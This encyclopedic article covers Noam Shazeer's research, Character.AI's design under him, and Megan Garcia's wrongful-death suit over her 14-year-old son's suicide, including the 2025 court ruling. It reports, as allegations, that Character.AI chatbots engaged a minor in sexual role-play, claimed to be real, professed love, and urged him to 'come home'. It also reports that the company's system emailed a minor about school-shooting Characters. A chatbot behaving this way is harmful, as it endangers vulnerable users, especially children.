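# Character.AI lawsuits and the debate over OpenAI hiring Noam Shazeer

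## Noam Shazeer, Google and the founding of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer is an American software engineer who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and co-founded Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented personas. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired him from Google. By then several families had sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn teenagers into sexual conversations, damaged their mental health and contributed to suicides. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died, had named Shazeer as a defendant, along with his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and Google. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Critics of the hire objected that this history had few consequences for Shazeer. In *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*, published by the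 technology news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré recalled Garcia's view, given in early 2025, that the two founders did not deserve to go on building products for people, and wrote that those in the AI industry evidently disagreed.

Shazeer became famous for the research he did at Google, which is why OpenAI wanted him. He left after Google refused to release a chatbot he had worked on, and the argument over his judgement began there.

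### Research at Google

Shazeer studied mathematics and computer science at Duke University and joined Google in 2000. Early on, he worked on spelling correction in Google Search, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). He is known as a researcher mainly for two papers from 2017.

The better-known paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), introduced the transformer. The leading language systems of the time mostly processed a sentence one word after another, and training was slow because each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once and calculates how much weight each should carry in interpreting the rest, an operation called attention. Because the comparisons run in parallel, the team could train a record-setting translation model in three and a half days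 on eight graphics chips.

"Attention Is All You Need" has eight authors, who state in a footnote that they contributed equally and are listed in random order. They credit Jakob Uszkoreit with the idea of replacing older sequential networks with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with the first working models. Shazeer proposed the formula for comparing words, a method for running several comparisons in parallel, and a way of marking word order. He is therefore accurately described as a co-inventor of the transformer rather than its inventor.

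The other paper, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), described a way to enlarge a neural network without a matching increase in computation. In an ordinary network, every part works on every input, so a larger network needs more computation. Shazeer and his colleagues split part of the network into many small networks, called experts, and added a gating network that selects a few of them for each input. One of their models had 4,096 experts and used four at a time. It needed about as much computation as far smaller models, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 24% lower. The "mixture of experts" idea dated from the early 1990s, and the team found a way to make it effective in very large language models.

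Both ideas are still in use. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on models from the family Shazeer co-led after returning to the company, describes them as mixture-of-experts transformers and cites both papers. Few engineers have helped develop two ideas this important to a rival's flagship product, so it is easy to see why a lab would pay heavily for one who has.

### Meena, LaMDA and Google's refusal

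The chatbot that led Shazeer to leave Google began as a project of De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer who worked on YouTube. The main account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business carried as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Around 2018, De Freitas began building Meena, a program that could hold a convincing conversation. Shazeer later said De Freitas had dreamed of such a program as a child.

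Outsiders first learned of Meena in January 2020 from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The first author, Daniel Adiwardana, is De Freitas under another surname. The team had trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Human judges then marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. The specificity score was meant to catch evasive replies, since a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was still judged sensible 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two scores, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Neither score measured safety, although the team used a filter to remove toxic or sensitive replies.

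Shazeer is not among the authors, who thank him twice for feedback and help. According to the Journal, he joined the project later, when the team renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) and gave it more data and computing power. Shorter accounts tend to leave this out. For example, an abstract of *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* (Kruppa and Thomas, 2024) credits Shazeer with developing the chatbot that Google refused to release.

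Google refused more than once to release the team's chatbots to the public, and the evidence about its reasons is clearest for Meena. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, told the Journal that the team asked for at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its GPT-2 model. He said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. For LaMDA, unnamed people told the Journal that De Freitas and Shazeer pushed for access for outside researchers, a public demonstration, and a place in Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not open it to the public.

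Current and former employees told the Journal that, besides safety, Google's leaders feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and some Google staff worried about a repeat. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years. He added that a research prototype is a long way from a product that is safe for people to use daily.

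In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, with the model playing the planet Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other. Google would not go further than demonstrations. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left late in 2021 and in November incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. "Eventually we decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said in an interview in January 2023. Google brought both men back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal in which it licensed the start-up's technology and hired its leaders without buying the company.

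When the Journal published its story, ChatGPT was a few months old and Google looked slow. Digital Trends' *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims* attributed the missed opportunity to excessive caution among Google's leaders, but the Journal's reporters acknowledged that Google's approach might prove prudent. The lawsuits against Character.AI have since made Google's caution look better, but it would be a stretch to say Google foresaw them, since nobody quoted in the Journal report mentions teenagers or emotional attachment.

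Some of LaMDA's developers had thought about attachment, though. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the system two months after the new company was incorporated. Shazeer is one of the paper's sixty authors, with a note that he did the work while at Google. The researchers wrote rules for the system's replies, including bans on promoting self-harm and on sexually suggestive content. Paid workers labelled some 48,000 remarks by whether they broke the rules, and the researchers used the labels to train a filter. They found that this extra training improved safety much more than making the model bigger did.

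The LaMDA paper also acknowledged that its method did not capture harm that builds up over time, such as when a user develops "a dependency relation" with the system. It noted that people extend social expectations to machines that behave like humans, and confide in them, even when they know they are talking to a machine. It listed LaMDA's potential to exploit users' trust as a subject for later research. The youngest age group in its tables of people who tested and rated the system was 18 to 24, a gap the paper did not discuss in connection with children.

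The paper described the risk of dependency eight months before Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Shazeer and De Freitas were two of its sixty authors, but there is no record of who wrote which passage, so the paper does not establish what Shazeer himself thought about dependency.

### What a companion chatbot is

Character.AI's product is a companion chatbot, a program that plays a lasting persona and that people use for company, role-play or emotional support. *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, a 2026 paper, reports that companies market such programs for friendship and romance. It lists Character.AI among the newer apps, with ten million downloads from Google's app store.

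On Character.AI, the personas are called Characters. A user, usually not an employee, writes a description and an opening greeting, and the company's language model then plays the part for anyone who starts a chat. The model produces every reply, which is relevant to the lawsuits. Early Characters ranged from Socrates to stock figures such as a psychologist. The LaMDA paper describes a close forerunner of this technique. Thoppilan and colleagues had their model play Mount Everest by giving it a single line of greeting in the mountain's voice, and judges found 91% of its replies consistent with the role.

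*Digital Companionship* (2025) contrasts ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI presents mainly as a tool for finding information and solving problems, with Replika, a companion app whose features encourage intimacy. People who use assistants tend to see a clear boundary between themselves and the program and to treat the exchange as a transaction. Designers of assistants and role-play systems can also want opposite things from the same reply. A role-play system fails at role-play when it drops its persona, but a user in a crisis may need it to do so.

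The line between companions and assistants is blurry in practice, since some people grow attached to assistants and others ask their companions for practical advice. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), the two increasingly run on the same underlying software, and companions are distinguished by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. This overlap makes Shazeer's record at Character.AI relevant to work at OpenAI. As Harrison Dupré pointed out, OpenAI also faces lawsuits from people who allege that long, intimate conversations with ChatGPT led users into delusions and suicide.

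### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Much of what the public knows about Character.AI comes from court papers, and how much they prove depends on the stage of the case. In the United States, a civil case, in which one party sues another, typically for money, begins with a complaint. In it, the plaintiff (the person suing) gives an account of what happened and argues that the defendant is legally responsible. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for what they file, and a complaint may quote real chat logs or company documents. But the plaintiff chooses the quotations and explains what caused the harm, and nobody has tested either at this stage, so a complaint proves only that someone has made an accusation.

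Defendants often respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a valid legal claim. If parents allege that a company knew its chatbot was sending sexual messages to children and did nothing, a judge who lets the claim proceed has decided that a company could be liable for such conduct, but not whether it happened. A dismissal may also leave the facts undecided, for example when the plaintiff sued in the wrong court.

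If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which both sides must hand over relevant documents and their witnesses answer questions under oath. This stage is the most likely to reveal what managers knew and when, although courts often let companies keep the material confidential. If the evidence leaves no real disagreement about the important facts, the judge can rule without a trial.

The parties can settle at any point, and most do so before trial. The defendant usually pays without admitting liability. Companies settle strong claims to avoid a verdict and weak ones to avoid legal costs and publicity, so a settlement alone doesn't show whether the company was at fault. Settling also ends discovery between those parties, which is one of the best chances to learn what happened inside the company.

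The family lawsuits that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 never went to trial. At a civil trial, a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, hears evidence from both sides and decides whether the plaintiff's case is more likely true than not. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction, and the loser can appeal. No verdict is needed to establish that the teenagers used Character.AI and that some of them died, but the claims that the chatbots caused the deaths, or that Shazeer could have prevented them, remain allegations.

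## How Character.AI was run under Shazeer, 2022 to August 2024

Character.AI opened its website to the public in September 2022, when it had roughly ten employees and Shazeer was chief executive. He stayed until August 2024, so he was in charge for the whole time that Garcia's son used the product. The parties to her lawsuit disputed how much he controlled the company's decisions. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, gave a US Senate subcommittee several documents from the case. In one, her lawyers called his control "absolute" and described him as the company's majority shareholder, sole director and main technical designer. In another, a sworn declaration from August 2025, Shazeer stated that he became a minority shareholder in March 2023, when the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round, and that one of the firm's partners joined the board soon afterwards.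 The two accounts may describe different periods. Either way, he was chief executive and helped build the model, and a chief executive can usually delay a release or insist on a safeguard.

### From a description to a conversation

Anyone with an account could make a Character. The company's user guide, *Character Book*, described a quick mode that took less than a minute and an advanced mode with more settings. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) describes each setting, largely from the company's instructions. The user typed a name, chose a picture, and could add a greeting, a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters. The longest field, called the definition, could hold any text, but people mostly used it for example dialogue, a few invented exchanges that showed the model how the Character talked. The user also chose whether the Character would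 be available to everyone, only to people with a link, or only to its creator.

A single model generated every Character's replies. Each time someone sent a message, it took in the creator's text and the recent conversation and predicted, word by word, what the Character would say next. In a January 2023 interview with the podcasters Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, Shazeer compared the process to "a really talented improvisational actor", a line they listed among the highlights in *Dig into the research breakthroughs behind ChatGPT*. In another podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), he explained that a name and a greeting were usually enough for a famous figure, because the model had probably already learned how such a person should behave. For anyone more obscure, the model relied on the example dialogue.

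A creator's instructions influenced a Character's behavior but could not guarantee it. Garcia alleges that a user could instruct a Character not to behave sexually towards people and that it would still do so. Creators could see how many people had chatted with their Character but not what was in the chats, so they could not check whether it followed their instructions. Only the company could see when a Character went wrong, which may weaken the case for holding users responsible, even though they made most of the Characters.

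People who chatted with a Character could edit its replies or rate them from one to four stars. A rating mostly affected that Character but had some influence on the whole system. The company also used conversations to train its model. In a March 2023 blog post quoted in Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, Sarah Wang, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who sat on Character.AI's board, praised companies that could create "a magical data feedback loop" of this kind. The problem is that ratings and chat logs record what people enjoy and come back to, which could include replies that flatter a lonely teenager.

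### What kept people talking

The chat screen looked like a messaging app, including the three dots that appear while someone is typing. Characters stammered, said "Uhm" and brought up new subjects themselves. A subscription, introduced in May 2023 at $9.99 a month, gave users faster replies and let them skip the queue when the site was busy. Subscribers could hear Characters speak from about November 2023, and everyone else could by March 2024. Two-way voice calls followed in June 2024.

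Garcia alleges that the company chose these features to make people, especially children, believe they were talking to a human. She also alleges that many Characters insisted they were real when asked. The site carried a reminder that Characters make everything up, so a user could have seen that warning and a Character's claim to be real in the same chat.

Shazeer gave a different reason for the human touches. He told No Priors that assistants such as Siri are boring because their single personality must offend nobody, and that people want to interact with something that "feels human". His solution was to let users invent as many personalities as they liked. His explanation and Garcia's are compatible, because the qualities that make a Character entertaining also make it harder to stop using and easier to mistake for a companion who cares.

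The Characters could remember only a short stretch of conversation. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview Wang conducted for her firm, Shazeer said the model could take in only a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) at once. He joked that a "lifelong friend" remembered the last half hour. Many people still used the Characters for hours a day. Shazeer had told No Priors that improving the model's memory was among the company's main priorities because users wanted their virtual friends to remember them.

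### Users, ages and filters

By April 2023, according to Shazeer, people who sent at least one message on a given day spent an average of about two hours on the site that day. In September 2023, Wang said the service had handled more than 20 billion messages since launch, that millions of people used it daily, and that the two-hour average had not changed. The site had 3.5 million daily visitors by January 2024.

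The staff grew more slowly. Character.AI had 22 employees in April 2023, and Shazeer told No Priors that 21 of them were engineers. According to his declaration, it had about 50 employees by that summer, when it hired its first general counsel, and about 150 by August 2024. So at least in early 2023, the company must have had very few people whose main job was user safety.

Figures for users' ages are rough. The vast majority of visitors in January 2024 were between 16 and 30. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, drawing on a Financial Times interview from later that year, describes the service as popular with people aged 13 to 25. Garcia's lawyers said children could use it from age 13, and one of her testers opened an account in June 2024 by giving that age.

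The app stores listed the mobile app, released in May 2023, as suitable for ages 12 and over. Garcia says the rating rose to 17 and over in about July 2024, and cites reviews by younger users complaining that they could no longer get in. The judge, summarizing her allegations, dated the change to August. Her complaint repeatedly describes the earlier rating as marketing to children under 13, but the only children under 13 it covered were twelve-year-olds. Her more important allegation is that the company put no real barrier in the way of minors, such as asking users to confirm that they were adults.

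The service had some moderation. When a host asked about safety in April 2023, Shazeer replied that users should know the conversations were fiction, and he mentioned filters meant to stop Characters from encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. Another filter blocked pornography, and he said there had been "a bit of protest around that."

There is less evidence about how well the filters worked. The chats that Garcia filed in court include sexual role-play with her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide in February 2024, so the filters missed at least some of what they were meant to catch. Garcia told the Senate that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or to alert an adult. Her lawyers listed the protections they believed it lacked, citing both founders' sworn testimony, but the list is blacked out in the public copy of their brief.

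### What Shazeer said about releasing early

From the beginning, Shazeer argued for releasing the technology and seeing what people did with it. Three weeks after the launch, he told the Washington Post that he loved "presenting language models in a very raw form". In the January 2023 interview, he told Ramamurthy and Krishnan that "the best applications are things we have not thought of." Garcia quotes him as admitting in the same conversation that the technology "was not perfect" and saying he wanted to let people "use it however they want".

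His best-known remark on the subject comes from the podcast No Priors. A host noted that some people spent many hours a day on the service and asked what sort of user he had in mind. Shazeer said he would "get something out there and let users decide what they think it's good for." He called the two-hour average "pretty wild" but also a great sign that people found value in the product. Harrison Dupré dates the interview to December 2023, but the podcast's transcript is dated 13 April 2023. The difference matters because by December a 13-year-old user, Juliana Peralta, had died by suicide. In April the mobile app did not yet exist, and Garcia's son opened his account the day after the episode came out.

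This is a reasonable and fairly common view of how people discover uses for a new technology. Shazeer compared language models to electricity and steam power, whose early developers could not have listed all their uses. In Axios HQ's *Character.AI CEO I think I got OpenAI started on that path*, he added that a company of about 35 people would never think of all the great uses by itself. But his argument is about benefits. Users may well find the best uses before the company does, but they, and 14-year-olds in particular, won't necessarily recognise the harmful ones.

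Shazeer came closest to discussing harm in the September 2023 interview with Wang, where he explained why he had chosen companionship as a first product. He said that anyone launching an AI doctor would have to go slowly to avoid giving false information. "But friends you can do really fast," he said, because a friend is entertainment and making things up is part of the appeal. He wanted to push the technology ahead now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems." When Wang contrasted AI friends with self-driving cars, which have to meet a stricter standard, Shazeer asked what standard people apply to a comic book.

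This reasoning is weak because it considers only one kind of harm, telling people something untrue. Unlike a comic book, a Character can answer its user and ask him to be faithful to it. Shazeer also knew that people were using the product for more than entertainment. Five months earlier he had told No Priors that many users were "lonely or troubled and need someone to talk to", and that some had adopted a video-game character as their therapist. He called the use of Characters for emotional support and relationships "just terrific". The LaMDA paper, which he co-wrote, had already raised the risk of dependency.

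Shazeer did not discuss in either interview what this reliance might do to a child, but neither interviewer asked him. Both conversations were friendly. Wang's firm had led the funding round, and Elad Gil, one of the two hosts of No Priors, had invested in it himself. Shazeer's silence about children is therefore weak evidence that he never thought about them.

Critics also quote Shazeer's statement on a February 2023 podcast that the product was meant to replace "your mom" rather than Google. Garcia told the Senate that Shazeer had bragged about it. Shazeer often joked in these interviews, once telling No Priors that the company would lose money on every user and make it up in volume, so it is risky to infer the company's intentions from a remark like this.

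His remarks about leaving Google deserve more weight because he repeated them and later gave a different account under oath. He told No Priors that large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything", and that at the start-up the founders had decided to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can." He told Wang there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun." In the 2025 declaration, however, he said his motive was to advance the AI industry, and his lawyers wrote that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" his decision to leave. That is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which he gave Google's reluctance to launch as his main reason for leaving. But brand risk is a danger to a company's reputation, so although the interviews show that he left because Google was too cautious for him, they do not show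 that he set out to avoid protecting users.

### Futurism's tests of moderation

In late 2024, after Shazeer had left, Futurism reporters examined which Characters users could find on the site. Harrison Dupré recalled in her June 2026 article that they easily found widely used Characters devoted to paedophilia, suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder coaching. Many treated these subjects as romantic or sexual, even when creators had presented the Characters as sources of support.

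Futurism then reported on Characters based on school shootings. Some simulated real attacks or played the killers, and others impersonated children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and Robb Elementary School in Texas. Together they had drawn millions of interactions. After the story ran, Character.AI's system emailed an address linked to a minor's account, encouraging the user to return to the school-shooting Characters, and the site kept recommending similar ones.

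The emails and recommendations are the most serious of these findings because the company's own software was promoting vile Characters to an account the company had reason to think belonged to a child. Their presence alone would be less serious, since a site that lets millions of people write Characters will always contain some vile ones that a determined reporter can find. Dupré's article does not give the company's response or indicate how common such Characters were.

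The tests took place after August 2024, so they are not direct evidence of how the site worked under Shazeer. The Characters had millions of interactions between them and could easily have been online for some time, but Dupré does not say when users made them. The design that allowed them, in which users were free to publish Characters and the company had to find the bad ones, dated from Shazeer's time as chief executive. The people who replaced him were responsible for failing to remove them in the autumn of 2024.

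### The Google deal

Shazeer said in his declaration that he began to consider returning to Google in about November 2023. He wanted to do basic AI research, which Character.AI, despite its many users, could not afford on the scale of the largest companies. Before deciding, he also met with Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and OpenAI about joining their research teams. He had therefore talked with OpenAI at least two years before he moved there in 2026.

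Character.AI announced the agreement with Google on 2 August 2024. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reports that the licence was non-exclusive. Some of the company's researchers moved to Google with the founders. Microsoft and Amazon had recently made similar arrangements with other start-ups, and regulators were already investigating whether these were effectively takeovers. According to Garcia's lawyers, the US Department of Justice was also investigating the Character.AI deal by September 2025.

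As part of the $2.7 billion deal, existing investors would sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). That was two and a half times its valuation in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Garcia, citing the New York Times, put Shazeer's share at between $750 million and $1 billion. Shazeer confirmed under oath that the company bought back his shares, but the amount is redacted in the public version of the court papers. If both estimates are right, he owned between 30% and 40% of the company, which is more consistent with his claim that he was a minority shareholder than with the claim by Garcia's lawyers that he held a majority.

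Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI. Dominic Perella, the general counsel, became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. In an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2024)), the company said that plenty of ready-made models were now available and that it would rely more on other firms' technology. A few months later, Perella told the Financial Times, in an interview quoted by EM360Tech, that "it got insanely expensive to train frontier models." He also said the staff had been split between those who wanted to build the most advanced models and those who cared more about the product.

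Garcia estimated that Character.AI cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, who at $9.99 each would have brought in less than $1.4 million a month. She alleged that the founders had never expected to make a profit and had used the company to pursue their research and make themselves more valuable to a large buyer. Heavy early losses are common for start-ups, so they are not evidence of what the founders intended.

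Garcia also predicted that the company would not last, and described the 18 months of funding she said Google was providing as a "wind down period". Shazeer understood that he had left the company with enough money for several years. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 26 months after the deal.

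## Megan Garcia's lawsuit and the May 2025 ruling

Megan Garcia, a lawyer who lives in Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Garcia told the Senate that hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed almost all of her claims to proceed in an *Order* (2025) signed on 20 May and filed the next day. The parties settled before trial, so no court has found that Garcia's account is true or that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

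### The events Garcia describes

Sewell opened his account two weeks after his 14th birthday. According to Garcia, he had become withdrawn by May or June 2023 and had left his school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was often tired in class and resisted anything that took him away from the app. Late that year he began paying for a subscription with a cash card meant for snacks. When his parents took away his phone, he looked for other devices, and once used his mother's computer, which he had borrowed for schoolwork, to open a new account.

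His parents found a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist suspected too much social media and did not know that Sewell used Character.AI, so no medical opinion from that time addresses whether the chatbot was harming him.

Most of Sewell's conversations were with Characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen. He used invented names such as Aegon and Daenero. Garcia alleges that several Characters engaged in sexual role-play with him, although he had mentioned his age in his chats, and that one called him "child" during such an exchange. The Daenerys Character told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

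The chat logs are the strongest evidence in the complaint because they do not depend on anyone's memory. But users could edit a Character's replies, and some replies in Sewell's chats are labeled "edited". Garcia acknowledges that she cannot tell whether the original versions were more or less harmful.

Garcia alleges that after Sewell mentioned suicide, the Daenerys Character kept returning to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and told him that his doubts were no reason to hold back. But in another exchange, which Conway reproduced from the complaint, Sewell promised to keep living for Daenerys's sake, apparently after the Character had asked him not to hurt himself.

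On 23 February 2024, after Sewell got into trouble at school, his parents took his phone and said they would keep it until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day about how painful it was that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone and logged on to Character.AI. He told the Daenerys Character that he would come home to her, then raised the possibility of doing so right now, and it urged him to. He died soon afterwards.

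Garcia considers this reply an encouragement to die. The messages do not mention death, and a model with only those lines as context could have treated them as part of a love story. It may have had little other context, given the Characters' short memory. This is a weak defence for the company, because a separate system for detecting talk of suicide would not have depended on the model's memory, and Garcia alleges that there was no such protection.

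Sewell sent the Character another message minutes before he died that might clarify what he meant. Garcia's lawyers described it as their most significant evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death, but the public copy of their brief leaves out the words. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read the message because the company claimed that his final messages were trade secrets.

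Sewell died on 28 February 2024, as stated in the complaint. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* also places his death in February, but Futurism has given the date as April 2024, and Conway's order misprints the year as 2025.

### What "grooming" means in the complaint

Garcia alleges that the defendants knew or should have known that children would be "groomed into sexually compromising situations". She does not define grooming, which usually means that an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. No person was writing the Characters' replies to Sewell, so the complaint uses the word for the Characters' professions of love and their sexual role-play with a boy who had said he was a minor. Garcia holds the defendants responsible because they designed the product and offered it to children.

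Garcia told the Senate that an adult who had sent the same messages would be in prison. The comparison is reasonable for judging the effect on a child, since a message can do harm whoever or whatever produces it, but it is less useful for judging intent. A model that continues whatever role-play it is given can produce sexual messages without anyone at the company wanting a child to receive them. Garcia accuses the defendants of deliberate abuse, but her negligence claims required only that they had failed to take reasonable care.

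### The claims and the defendants

Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. At a hearing in April 2025, she agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit. Two of her claims were for strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. One alleged a defective design and the other a failure to warn of the danger. She also claimed negligence, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Other claims sought damages for her son's death and for her loss of his companionship. Sewell's father joined the suit in July 2025. The revised complaint had ten claims, seven of them against Shazeer.

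Most of the detailed allegations concern Character.AI as a company. Garcia alleges that it let children use its service without a real age check, made Characters seem human and trained its model on sexually explicit material. In one of her tests, a Character that was never supposed to kiss anyone described kissing the tester within a few exchanges. This was only one short test, but it supports the claim that creators could not reliably control their Characters.

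The complaint also lists changes the company could have made, including removing the typing dots and the "um"s, displaying warnings more prominently, restricting sexual material to adults, and preventing Characters from claiming to be real people. Some would have been easy to make, but others, such as stopping the model from using the word "I", would have made role-play almost impossible.

Garcia accuses Google of supplying money, staff, technology and computing power for a product it had considered too risky to release under its own name. She argues that this made Google a co-creator of Character.AI.

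Garcia alleges that Shazeer designed and programmed much of the model, directed the company's conduct, and left Google to escape its safety rules. She also alleges that he knew the product was dangerous and released it to children anyway for profit. As evidence that he knew, she cites the LaMDA paper's warning about how people respond to humanlike machines.

Some of the most serious allegations are made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet confirm. These include the allegations that several sources had warned Shazeer and De Freitas against releasing such a product, and that the two men had an understanding with Google that they would leave to get around its policies. But nobody disputes that Shazeer ran the company and co-wrote the LaMDA paper.

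In September 2025 Garcia's lawyers added a sworn statement by Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google from 2018 to 2020. Gebru and seven co-authors had warned in a paper that programs designed to imitate humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". She said Google fired her in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Shazeer was working at Google at the time, but Gebru does not say she discussed the risks with him. Her statement shows that people at Google knew of the danger, but the LaMDA paper is better evidence that Shazeer himself knew.

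The founders and Google objected that Garcia had lumped them together. Conway found her complaint "not a model of clarity" but specific enough for each defendant to know what it had to answer. The objection still matters when assessing Shazeer's safety record, because the complaint often attributes decisions, such as the app's age rating, to "Defendants" without identifying who made them.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

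All the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. They relied on the right of Character.AI's users to receive the Characters' output. Conway agreed that a company could defend its customers' rights, citing a case in which the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who were not allowed to buy its beer. But the defendants still had to persuade her that a language model's output was speech.

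They compared Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people talking on social media. Conway replied that they had not explained how the cases were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, so she wanted to know whether a language model's output was expressive in a similar way.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people at the platform have made about which messages to exclude. She asked whether the same would be true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones qualified. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more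 like the AI tool's decisions, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Conway refused to end the case on free-speech grounds before seeing any evidence. She did not decide that the output was unprotected, and the defendants could have raised the free-speech argument again later. The title of the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), goes further than the ruling did.

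Free-speech advocates still thought the judge had made a serious mistake. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US civil liberties group, called her analysis "cursory" and argued that courts had rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. It also pointed out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case.

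The law professor Eric Goldman made the most detailed criticism in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that stringing words together is speech, and that Conway was plainly wrong to doubt it. He also criticised her for not discussing a recent Illinois ruling that had rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. That ruling did not bind a Florida court, but it involved a similar complaint.

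Goldman is persuasive on the meaning of speech, since a reader can take an idea from a sentence however it was produced. But he accepted that Conway could have asked who was speaking, which is close to the question Barrett had raised. He blamed the defendants for leaving this unclear. They relied on the rights of listeners and avoided describing themselves as the publishers of the Characters' words. He thought this might help them in other cases, such as defamation suits. Their caution is understandable, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own has a stronger free-speech defence but also accepts more responsibility for what the chatbot told a 14-year-old.

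### Whether the app is a product

Strict product liability in Florida applies only to products. The standard examples are physical objects such as cars and chairs, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court rejected a mother's product liability claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's content. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that Garcia's claims were also about content.

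Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court had treated that app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea it conveyed. Garcia had complained about what the Characters wrote, but she had also alleged defects such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to block indecent material.

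Garcia had framed her case similarly. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes her argument that the issue was the defendants' decision to design a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave as it did. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as extending to AI chatbots the reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

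Goldman called the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argued that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He added that an app could not be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment prevented the government from requiring such checks. This last point soon looked weaker, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

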